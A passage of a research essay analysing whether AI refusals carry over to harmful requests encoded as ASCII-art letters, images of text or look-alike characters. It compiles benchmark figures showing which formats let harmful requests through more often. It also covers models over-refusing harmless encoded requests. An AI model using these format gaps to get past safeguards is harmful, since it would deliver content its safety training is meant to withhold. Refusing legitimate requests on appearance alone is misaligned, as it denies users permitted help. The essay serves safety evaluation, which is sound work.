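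These figures give a rough idea of how fast models' judgement would have to improve. The share of pictures recognised grew by a factor of about 1.7 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If the share of drawn requests that models can decode grew at the same pace, and nothing else changed, the share of decoded requests that get past the model's judgement would have to fall by about 40% to keep exposure the same. The factor for the two Gemini models is about three, so the share that gets past would have to fall by about two thirds. These are only rough magnitudes, because choosing among four animals is a poor stand-in for decoding a message.

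*ASCIIBench*, from December 2025, makes it hard to say how good any of these models was. *ASCIIBench* also shows a model a drawing and four options. It has 5,135 drawings in 752 classes, and its text-only scores are far higher for the stronger models:

| Model | *ASCIIBench* | ASCIIEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.23% | 43.40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.60% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.39% | not tested |
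| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.98% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.54% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.89% | 27.22% |

After correction for guessing, GPT-4o recognised 74% of the drawings in *ASCIIBench* and 25% of those in *ASCIIEval*. Memory of drawings seen in training can't easily explain the gap, since both benchmarks took their drawings from public online galleries. The choice of wrong options is a likelier cause. *ASCIIEval* takes them from the same group as the right answer, and a model has to read a drawing much more closely to tell a cat from a fox than to tell a cat from an aeroplane. Words left inside drawings could also have raised the *ASCIIBench* score. *ASCIIBench* removed signatures and tags, but *ASCIIEval* had annotators look specifically for words.

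The ranking of the models is also odd, with GPT-5-mini scoring 15 points below the older GPT-4o-mini. *ASCIIBench* allowed at most 50 tokens of output, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, so the score may reflect what a GPT-5-generation model can do with almost none. If so, much of the gain that ASCIIEval recorded for GPT-5 could come from reasoning rather than better perception. Nobody has tested this directly by running the same model on the same drawings with reasoning on and off, except at a small scale, as described below.

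Jia and colleagues also found that ASCIIEval scores correlated with scores on a benchmark about tables (0.78) and one about pictures written as code (0.85). They read this as a sign of one shared skill. If they are right, training that makes a model better at tables would also make it better at reading ASCII art. That would matter a lot here, because developers have strong commercial reasons to improve how models handle tables but none to work on ASCII art. But strong models tend to do well at everything, so general ability alone could produce much the same correlations.

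### What a model picks up from a drawing

Text-only models in ASCIIEval did worse as the drawings got larger. Jia and colleagues attribute this to where the clues are. In a small drawing, a few neighbouring characters can show a dog's muzzle, and that cluster may have appeared many times in the training data. In a large drawing, the muzzle covers several rows, and no single run of characters is recognisable. The model then has to combine rows, which its input makes hard.

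Drawn words are more like the large drawings. In the CAT drawing from earlier, the C and the T differ only in the rows below the top bar. The second row contains the left edge of the C, two strokes of the A and the stem of the T, in that order, before the model sees any more of the C. A model that recognises clusters within a row will get very little from this.

Astrological signs are perhaps the nearest thing in ASCIIEval to letters. They belong to a class called symbols, along with company logos, and every model struggled with this class too. Models can type the right astrological symbols when asked, but they fail to recognise the same shapes made of other characters. The class has only 38 drawings, though, and just 11 of them are astrological.

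Another experiment is weaker evidence of robust perception than it first appears. Jia and colleagues took 100 drawings that Llava-v1.6-34B, an open model, had identified correctly, and replaced some of the visible tokens with spaces. With a fifth of those tokens gone, the model still got 84% right from text alone, compared with 94% for a person. But it scored only 28.62% on the whole benchmark, barely above chance. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses that didn't depend on the drawing, so removing part of it would not have changed them.

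Better evidence for perception comes from inside the models. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, part of the Anthropic notes mentioned earlier, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) traced the feature that responds to drawn eyes. One underscore, the slashes of a forehead and two @ signs were enough to activate it. The response also changed with the number of characters in each line, so the model was using layout as well as the symbols themselves. When the researchers suppressed a feature tied to smiling while the model was drawing an ASCII face, the model drew a frown instead.

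The same work shows that order matters for parts other than eyes. In a human artist's dog, written as drawing code, the nose came before the eyes and no nose feature responded. One did respond after the researchers moved the nose to a later line. Code can be reordered without changing the picture, but the rows of a drawn letter have to stay in order, starting from the top. A model therefore has to keep track of several unfinished letters at once and identify them near the bottom of the drawing, or go back over the rows in its reasoning.

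### Reasoning and training

Jia and colleagues tried to improve Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that scored 28.28% on ASCIIEval. Letting it think before answering lowered its score to 27.21%, and training it on a separate set of nearly 12,000 labeled drawings lowered its score to 26.23%. The training set was noisy, and a person who tried 100 of its drawings got only 70% right. But the same set worked well for a model that received images, so the noise can't fully explain the lower score after training.

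A third method worked. The researchers gave GPT-5 each drawing as both text and an image, and had it explain how the parts of the drawing lead to the answer. They kept the 6,309 explanations that ended in the right answer and trained Qwen3-8B to write the explanation before the answer. Qwen3-8B then scored 35.66%, above models many times its size and 0.01 percentage points above Gemma 3 27B.

Jia and colleagues think the model learned to split a drawing into short strings, match each against fragments from its training, and combine the matches into a guess, rather than learning to see the drawing. This method works when a dog's muzzle is always drawn in much the same way, but would fail on a dog in an unfamiliar style. The explanations also give some reason for doubt, since in one that the researchers checked, GPT-5 had described a string of characters that did not occur in the drawing. If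 the tokenizer is the real obstacle, as they suspect, more training of this kind would soon stop helping.

Their doubt is reasonable but untested. Researchers could test it by drawing the same objects with different characters, which would keep the shapes but change the fragments. A model that had memorised fragments would lose most of its gain. This matters for drawn words because anyone can draw an A with # signs, dots or asterisks, and a model that depends on familiar fragments would have to learn each style separately.

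The failure of thinking in an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about large models. In a January 2026 benchmark, Hou and colleagues gave models text maps, trees and game boards, along with pairs of random-looking pictures made of characters. In the picture task, a model had to list every position where the two pictures differed. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses differences or reports ones that don't exist.

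| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of a drawn tree | 43% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| Map of a box-pushing game | 48% | 98% | 79% | 99% |
| Five in a row, diagonal lines | 34% | 94% | 30% | 81% |
| Differences between two pictures (F1) | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The DeepSeek columns are the more useful comparison because R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as V3, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in almost every way. In its reasoning, R1 wrote out the rows of a board character by character, which separated characters that the tokenizer had grouped together. This took a lot of text. GPT-5 used an average of 6,624 tokens to compare two pictures, while GPT-4 used 79. When Hou and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, its score dropped from 0.95 to 0.58 on the pictures and from 97% to 42% on diagonal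 lines.

Small models gained much less, which matches the result for Qwen3-8B. On the box-pushing maps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 29%, and a version trained to imitate R1's reasoning got 11%. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version got 69% and the original got 37%, but neither could compare the two pictures at all. A small model makes mistakes while copying out the characters, and its later reasoning builds on them.

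Decoding ability depends partly on how much a model is allowed to write. With a short budget, a model can be almost unable to read a layout that it reads almost perfectly with a long one. A developer who raises the default reasoning effort therefore raises d without any training. Drawn words require one more step. Once R1 has listed the characters in two pictures with their positions, it can find the differences by a simple rule. To read a drawn word, a model must also recognize which letter the positions form, such as an A.

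### Teaching models to draw

Some researchers have tried to teach spatial skill more directly. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) used small grid maps of up to eight labelled objects. Each map comes with a description of where objects are, such as one being to the upper left of another. A model could turn the description into a map or the map into a description.

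Every model read maps better than it drew them. GPT-4.1 got 72.5% of relations right when describing a map and 53.6% when drawing one. Qwen3-30B got 55.8% and 29.2%. Giving models a finished map also helped them answer questions. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% correctly from the description alone, 90.1% from the map alone and 92.8% with both. When models had to draw their own map before answering, most did slightly worse than with no map, because they relied on a bad drawing.

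Huang and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples. One learned to draw maps, another to describe them, and the third to do both.

| Qwen3-30B | Draws maps correctly | Describes maps correctly | Answers from a description | Answers from a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2% | 55.8% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Trained to draw | 67.9% | 53.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Trained to describe | 24.1% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 87.4% |
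| Trained on both | 64.6% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 81.3% |

The paper's main claim, about the third column of scores, is that learning to draw maps made the model better at spatial questions in ordinary prose, even though it drew nothing while answering them. The model also gained 9.9 points on StepGame, 17.0 on one of the bAbI tasks and 43.3 on SpartQA, three older tests of spatial language that contain no ASCII art. Huang and colleagues conclude that drawing builds a general understanding of space.

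The last column matters more for reading, and there the copy trained to draw became worse at answering questions from a map. Only the copy trained to describe maps improved, so spatial skill is evidently not a single ability. The copy trained to describe also gained 44.2 points on SpartQA, slightly more than the copy trained to draw, although it lost 6.1 on StepGame. The untrained model scored 26.5% on SpartQA and may have had trouble with the form of the questions, which almost any related training would fix. The evidence for a general spatial skill is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

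Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025), in *From Building Blocks to Planning*, got large gains in a very small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to move, turn and resize a shape outlined in # signs on a grid to match a target in at most five steps. They first trained it on 12,000 examples of single steps. They then froze those weights and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small add-on that chose the sequence of steps.

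The highest possible reward was 2.7, excluding a bonus for finishing. The untrained model earned 0.070, less than the 0.912 expected from random moves. Training on single steps alone lowered its reward to −0.068. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 1.626, and the two together raised it to 2.457. The researchers then stopped updating the grid after each move, so the model had to keep track of the shape without seeing it. The model with both kinds of training still earned 1.717, while the one with reinforcement learning alone fell to −0.216.

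Even a tiny model can learn to work with shapes in text, given the right practice in the right order. But Tahmasbi and colleagues tested theirs on the kind of puzzle it had trained on, and the puzzles didn't require it to identify shapes. Huang and colleagues' maps don't require this either, because every object carries a typed label. A model could become excellent at both tasks without learning to read a drawn letter. These results suggest that a few thousand examples might help a lot if a developer wanted to teach a model to read drawn letters. Programs can produce such examples quickly, and Chong's took about a hundredth of a second each.

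### Grid puzzles in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the third, the solver plays an unfamiliar game without instructions and must find out from its own moves how the game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Results*, the list kept by the foundation that runs the benchmarks, includes these scores from 2026:

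| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 15 | 22.7% | 1.9% | not listed |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
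| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

According to R&D World, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched earlier in 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3's games but already solved over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It could evidently read grids well enough and lacked something else, so higher ARC-AGI-3 scores since the launch don't show that models learned to read grids in those few months.

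One game in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* suggests that a model can read a grid correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement in the first level. In the next level it discovered that it could move the mirror's axis, but then convinced itself of rules about punching holes that the game did not have.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored much higher on the same games when it could retain more of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The 37-point difference was due to memory rather than how well the model perceived the games.

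In its notes, Astra also turned each scene into a compact code of its own, with coordinates for the objects and short rules for what they do. One note gives the turn number and records that the player is at (24,20), empty-handed and facing west. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar but much clumsier when it copied out a game board one character at a time. Both models replaced the picture with a list they could reason about in order.

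Some of this should carry over to drawn words. A model that can trace a shape through a grid, detect a hole in it and compare it with another shape has most of the skills needed to tell an O from a C. If the model can first recover the rows and columns, reading a drawn word looks easier than a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, because the alphabet is small and the shapes are familiar.

Recovering the characters' positions may be the harder part. ARC puzzles are available as files in which each cell of the grid is a separate number, with a definite place and one of a few colours. To read a drawn word, a model has to work out every position from the tokens. ARC-AGI scores also don't separate models that read the grid as text from models that looked at an image. Developers compete openly on ARC-AGI and have reason to train for puzzles like these, whereas hardly anyone competes on drawn letters. High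 ARC-AGI scores still make it likely that late-2026 models read drawn words much better than GPT-5.2 did in Chong's test, but they don't show how much better, or how long the models need to think.

Tools could make a model's own ability to read character pictures less important. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run programs. For each game, Astra built its own software to read the board, including a maze solver that it later extended to predict the movements of guards. A few lines of code can list the exact position of every # in a drawing, however the tokenizer splits the text. For a model working as an agent on a computer, d would then depend on both the model and its tools, and a test in a plain chat window would underestimate it.

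## What changes when a model can look at the text as an image

A multimodal model takes images as well as text, so a user can send it a picture of a drawing made of characters. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, which enter the language model alongside the tokens from typed text. The rows are already lined up in the picture, so the model no longer has to work out each character's column from uneven chunks of text. The decoding chance d could therefore jump even if the model gets no better at reading typed characters.

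### Pictures made of characters

Jia and colleagues gave models the ASCIIEval drawings as typed characters, as an image, and as both together, with the same four answer choices each time. The last column shows the image scores after the earlier correction for guessing.

| Model | Text only | Image only | Both | Share recognised from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 87.81% | 86.40% | 84% |
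| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.65% | 83.07% | 81.64% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 43.40% | 82.62% | 75.41% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.49% | 60.69% | 58.33% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.29% | 40.41% | 36.68% | 21% |

GPT-4o recognised about three times as many drawings from images as from typed characters.

All five commercial models scored lower when given both the typed text and the image than when given the image alone, even though they could have ignored the typed version. GPT-4o lost about seven points and GPT-5 only 1.4, so the problem may be shrinking in newer models. A few open models scored slightly higher with both, but they were poor at reading the images to begin with.

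Image input helps most with large drawings. As drawings got larger, models did worse when given them as typed characters but better when given them as images, at least up to about 800 characters. Jia and colleagues think the images get easier because large drawings look more like the photographs and posters that models train on. Drawn words resemble the larger drawings, so images should help with them too.

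The results for symbols are less encouraging. GPT-5 identified all the well-known logos from images, but models' scores still dropped sharply on the few letter-like astrological signs.

### Reading the characters or seeing the shape

Several newer open models were worse at this than older ones. Alibaba's Qwen-VL scored 52.32% on the images, while its successor of about the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 34.83%. The older Llava-v1.5-7B got 62.18%.

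Jia and colleagues blame training in optical character recognition, which means extracting text from images. A model with a lot of this training may recognize the brackets and slashes in a text drawing of a dog but miss the dog. Among the open models, higher scores on two benchmarks for reading text in images went with lower scores on ASCIIEval. This correlation could have other causes, but a second experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the images in four steps, the newer Qwen model's score rose at every step, from 34.83% to 52.32%, the same as the old model's score. The lower resolution hid the separate characters but left the overall shape.

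Training worked even better, with the model's score reaching 75.83% after Jia and colleagues fine-tuned it on their training drawings, this time as images. Adjusting only the image encoder gave 75.48%, while adjusting only the language part gave 35.99%, so the weakness was evidently in how the model turned pixels into tokens. Training on the same drawings as typed text had not improved Qwen3-8B at all, so a developer would find it much easier to teach a model to recognise such drawings through images.

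To read a word drawn with text characters, the model has to see that a dozen # signs form an A, and then read the A as part of CAT. Practice with small print helps with the second step but may interfere with the first.

### Drawing the text before reading it

A model can read drawn words poorly even when it sees them as an image. In an early test, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024), in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, turned words drawn with typed characters into plain images and asked GPT-4o to read them. It got 22.0% right, slightly less than the 24.8% it got from the typed characters. It sometimes seemed to confuse reading the small characters with reading the large letters they formed. At other times it answered with phrases like "hello world", perhaps because drawn text is common on programmers' websites.

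The method the paper is named after lets the model decide how to draw the text. GPT-4o receives the typed characters and writes a short program to draw them. A computer runs the program and returns the picture to GPT-4o, which then answers.

| Drawn with characters | Answering directly | Reasoning in words first | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.6% | 21.6% | 66.0% |
| English words | 24.8% | 27.2% | 66.4% |
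| Japanese kanji | 1.1% | 1.1% | 73.8% |

The words came in five styles. Without a whiteboard, GPT-4o succeeded only in the two styles where the word's own letters appeared among the characters, and it scored zero in the other three. With a whiteboard, it scored 92.1%, 78.0% and 11.8% in those three, but it fell from 100% to 42.1% in the style that only decorated the typed word. Even a good drawing didn't guarantee a correct answer, since GPT-4o correctly read only 80.8% of the original images that the drawn digits came from.

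Menon and colleagues told GPT-4o, now an old model, to draw. Today's agents can run programs and open image files, so they could do this unprompted. In the ARC tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software to read game boards, which is related to but different from making a picture to look at. It is unclear how often agents would turn typed drawings into images without being told to. If they did so regularly, models would receive these drawings as images even when no user had sent an image, and refusals would have to work on images too.

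### Do refusals follow words into an image?

Most tests of models reading text as an image use ordinary printed words rather than ASCII art. They show what a model does once it can read the letters, which is the step that matters for judgement.

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, set the standard that a model that responds safely to a request in one form should respond safely to every other form with the same meaning. They sent six models from 2024 the same 500 harmful requests in three forms: as text, with the sensitive part in one image, and with that part spread over several images. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least some harmful content.

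| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models refused harmful requests shown as a single image roughly as often as they refused the same requests in text, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the image versions much less often. The image versions also needed extra instructions, so they differed from the text versions in slightly more than format.

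A model can also give few harmful answers because it refuses most requests, harmful or not. Broomfield and colleagues took 90 harmless requests, encoded each in two ways across several images, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of them. On harmful requests in the same two encodings, it gave harmful answers to only 13%, the lowest share of the six models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 44% but refused only 12.78% of the harmless requests. If every harmful request without a harmful answer counts as refused, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate was about 18 points higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and GPT-4o's was about 43 points higher. By that measure, GPT-4o was better at telling the two kinds of request apart, even though it gave harmful answers more often. These gaps are rough because the harmless requests were everyday tasks on different themes, and the scoring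 method couldn't distinguish a refusal from a failure to decode. They are also weak evidence about plain pictures, since both encodings required the model to put pieces together.

The models' failure to read the images certainly explains some of the low scores in that study. In Welsh and Tamil, they understood 44.82% of requests as text but only 2.83% as images. More worryingly, *Text2VLM* (2025) found that open models read words in images less well than typed words and also refused requests in images much less often.

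Newer open models do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten of them on 472 harmful requests. In one version the request was typed. In another, the typed question was neutral and the harmful words appeared only in the image. A third version attached a blank image to the typed request. These are the refusal rates for half of the models, with the average for all ten:

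| Model | Typed | Typed, with a blank image | Harmful words only in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 92.5% | 87.5% |

Moving the harmful words into the image lowered the score by only about five points on average. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the drop shrank from 13 points in the smallest model to almost nothing in the largest. This fits the prediction that better spatial reasoning will close the safety gap, although the series has only three models and the largest has little room left to improve.

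Under the same neutral question, the models also refused harmful words in an image more often than pictures of harmful scenes (61.7% versus 10.4% for GLM-4.1V). Li and colleagues found an average of 88 internal units per model, less than 0.01% of the total, that drove refusals of typed requests. Switching these off lowered refusals of typed requests by 9 to 33 points and also lowered refusals when images were present. The same search on harmful pictures found at most nine units, and switching those off had no consistent effect. The models probably read the words in an image and then refuse through the mechanism they learned for text. That mechanism would help a model refuse harmful drawn words it can read, but might not help with a drawn picture of something dangerous.

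The study didn't test harmless words in an image under the same neutral question, so its results can't be used to calculate a harm gap for that format. The models did refuse between 10.6% and 59.9% of unrelated harmless questions paired with images of harmful words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem with an internal refusal signal taken from text. The signal made models refuse more unsafe images without any training on images, but it could also make them refuse safe ones.

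Models also seem to reason less about text in an image. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), 18 models lost an average of 15.2 points of accuracy on knowledge questions when the text was given as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that image input led models to write much shorter answers and skip step-by-step reasoning, and that light fine-tuning closed the gap. *TokenSwap* (2026) found smaller losses in reasoning models. None of these results concerns refusals, but if a model needs to reason before it recognises a harmful request, skipping that step would lower s, the chance that it recognises the harm and declines.

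### A blank image can change refusals too

Part of any difference between text and images may come from the presence of an image, regardless of the words. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 typed harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

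They separated a model's judgement from its general readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

*separation = z(H) − z(F)*

*threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

Separation measures how well refusals distinguish the two kinds of request. The threshold is how alarming a request must be before the model refuses it, so a model with a lower threshold refuses more requests of both kinds.

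The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect, while the same amount of filler text mostly did not.

| Model | Harmful refused, before and after | Harmless refused, before and after | Harm gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 50 → 23 points |
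| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | 47 → 21 points |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | 68 → 68 points |

In the last row, the harm gap is misleading without the two refusal rates. MiMo failed to refuse three times as many harmful requests when it was given the image, but its harm gap didn't change.

Zhang and colleagues say their results refute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text of the query and not on the image, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Both found that a blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter and hardly changed how often Qwen3-VL-8B refused harmful requests. The large change in the 8B model was on harmless requests that sounded risky, which Li and colleagues did not test. In all 22 settings, the models still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones with the blank image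 attached. The text still matters a great deal, but the image also matters, especially for borderline requests.

A fair test of whether refusals carry over should therefore compare words in an image with typed words plus a blank image. In Li and colleagues' table, this comparison raises the measured loss from 13 points to 23 for Qwen3-VL-2B and lowers it from 17.5 points to about 10 for GLM-4.1V.

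### Text training carries over only partly

The most direct evidence on training comes from Pan, Fu and colleagues' *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025). They asked a model to describe each input, then counted only the requests it had understood. The share of these requests that drew harmful answers is close to 1 − s.

Separate copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model with weak safety training, received different kinds of further safety training. Two were trained by the same method, on pairs of better and worse answers, but one was trained only on text and the other on images with text.

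| Version of MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Harmful answers, typed requests | Harmful answers, words in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.62% | 62.32% |
| Extra safety training on text | 5.72% | 40.48% |
| Extra safety training on images with text | 5.74% | 15.59% |

The original model was four times as likely to give a harmful answer when the words were in an image, even though it had understood them. This clearly shows that a model can decode a request without judging it well. Training on text cut the harmful answers to image requests by about a third, while training on images cut them by three quarters and worked just as well on typed requests. These results come from one model, and the two training sets also differed in content. A third copy, trained on another set of images and text, reached 13.56%, so the advantage of image training probably isn't an accident of one dataset.

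Results for commercial models are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.83% of the requests it understood when they came in a single format, and to 19.76% when text was combined with an image, video or audio. The rates for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.25% and 9.34%, so the newer model did worse on the combinations. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) rated GPT-5.2 the most consistently safe of the models it tested, but found that all of them became much less safe under deliberate attack, both with text alone and with images. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) lists text and image safety separately, but gives only small changes from the previous model, of 0.10% and 0.33%, so a reader can't tell whether the model is safer with text or with images.

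### An easier way to read and a second format to protect

Image input both closes and widens safety gaps. It removes most of the difficulty the best models have with the spatial layout of pictures made of characters. It also makes drawn words easier to read, though the only direct measurements are from GPT-4o in 2024. But it lets users send the same request as an image, and refusals learned from text work less reliably on images unless the developer has trained the model for them.

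Someone who can choose the format will choose the one that works better, so the exposure that counts is the higher of the two. If the usefulness of the answers is the same and the model never refuses on appearance alone, images are no more dangerous than typed drawings only when

*1 − s(image) ≤ [d(typed) / d(image)] × [1 − s(typed)]*

Suppose a model decodes 10% of typed drawings when they are given as text and lets through half of the requests it decodes, for an exposure of 0.05. If it decodes 90% of the same drawings as images and lets through only a fifth of those requests, its exposure is 0.18. It refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes, but its exposure is more than three times as high because it decodes nine times as many. To keep its exposure at 0.05 with images, it could let through only about 5.6% of the requests it decodes.

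The results from MiniCPM-o and the larger Qwen models suggest that training can largely extend a model's refusals to words printed in an image. Whether the same training would work for drawn words depends on how the model reads them. If it recognizes the letters, the refusals it learned for text can apply. A model that mostly sees # signs but can guess the request from their shape may behave quite differently, and none of these safety tests covers that case.

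## Whether refusals follow meaning once an encoded request is read

A model can understand a harmful request and still answer it, as MiniCPM-o did with words in images. The three predictions differ on how often this will happen as reading improves, or, in the formula, whether s rises with d. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harm gap, came closest to measuring this for encoded text.

### What harmless requests reveal

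Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They sent each request to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first in plain text and then in look-alike characters. The encoded requests came inside a short template stating that the text was encoded.

| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Harm gap | Look-alikes: harmful refused | Look-alikes: harmless refused | Harm gap |
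|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Encoding harmful requests in look-alikes narrows the gap between the four models' refusal rates from up to 57 percentage points in plain text to 8. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points through chance alone. Encoding widens the gap on harmless requests, where the models refuse at nearly the same rate in plain text, but Llama refuses 99% of the encoded requests and Qwen refuses 30%.

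Models without heavy safety training can also become this strict. Mistral refused barely a third of harmful requests in plain text but 91% of them in look-alikes. Its harm gap fell by only 9 points, which could be chance, but the drops in the other three models are too large to be chance.

Poor reading doesn't explain why the models refused harmless requests either. They could restate between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests, and they read the harmless ones about equally well. Tülu 3 had the largest difference, restating 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones.

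Some of these "refusals" may still be confusion. The judge, another language model, counted irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the encoded text as refusals. Two models from other companies checked a sample of its refusals, and one put 63% of them in these two groups while the other put 49%. Leaving out the replies that repeated the text hardly changed the harm gaps for look-alikes, but irrelevant replies remain in the count.

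The formula gives a rough value of s for Qwen if we assume that it misjudges harmless requests as often as in plain text (f = 0.11) and that all its extra refusals are reactions to the strange characters. Then b is about 0.21 and s about 0.89, close to the 0.92 in plain text. Qwen's harm gap would have shrunk by 20 points with almost no change in its judgement. The same calculation can't give a useful s for Llama because b comes out at about 0.99. Llama's blanket refusal covers almost every request, so nobody can tell how well it would judge the requests if it considered them.

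### Separating the instructions from the characters

An encoded request differs from a plain one in both its characters and its template. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues also put ordinary, readable requests inside the template. The total loss then splits into two parts:

*harm gap lost = (plain − template alone) + (template alone − template with look-alikes)*

The first part is the effect of the instructions, and the second that of the characters. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

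| Model | Gap, plain text | Gap, template alone | Gap, template with look-alikes | Lost to the template | Lost to the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

The template alone removed most of Llama's harm gap. When it announced an encoding but the text was left unchanged, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 10%. In Qwen, the template made no measurable difference, and changing the characters caused the whole loss. Tülu 3 resembles Llama, since its loss from the changed characters could be due to chance. Mistral's apparent gain from the template could also be due to chance.

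Llama therefore scored zero mostly because it reacted to an announcement in its instructions. A test that tells models they are looking at drawn letters would need the same control. Without it, researchers could mistake a reaction to the instructions for a reaction to the drawing.

### A second alphabet that three models read perfectly

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings and rejected most of them. Two were unreadable to every model, and with three others the models repeated the encoded text so often that the refusal rates meant little. Apart from look-alikes, only mathematical bold letters, a character set intended for formulas, gave usable results on more than one model.

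| Model | Messages decoded | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 59% | 41% | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 86% | 9% | 77 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 100% | 44% | 6% | 38 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

Mistral is a real counterpart to invented model C, and it would come first on a benchmark of harmful requests.

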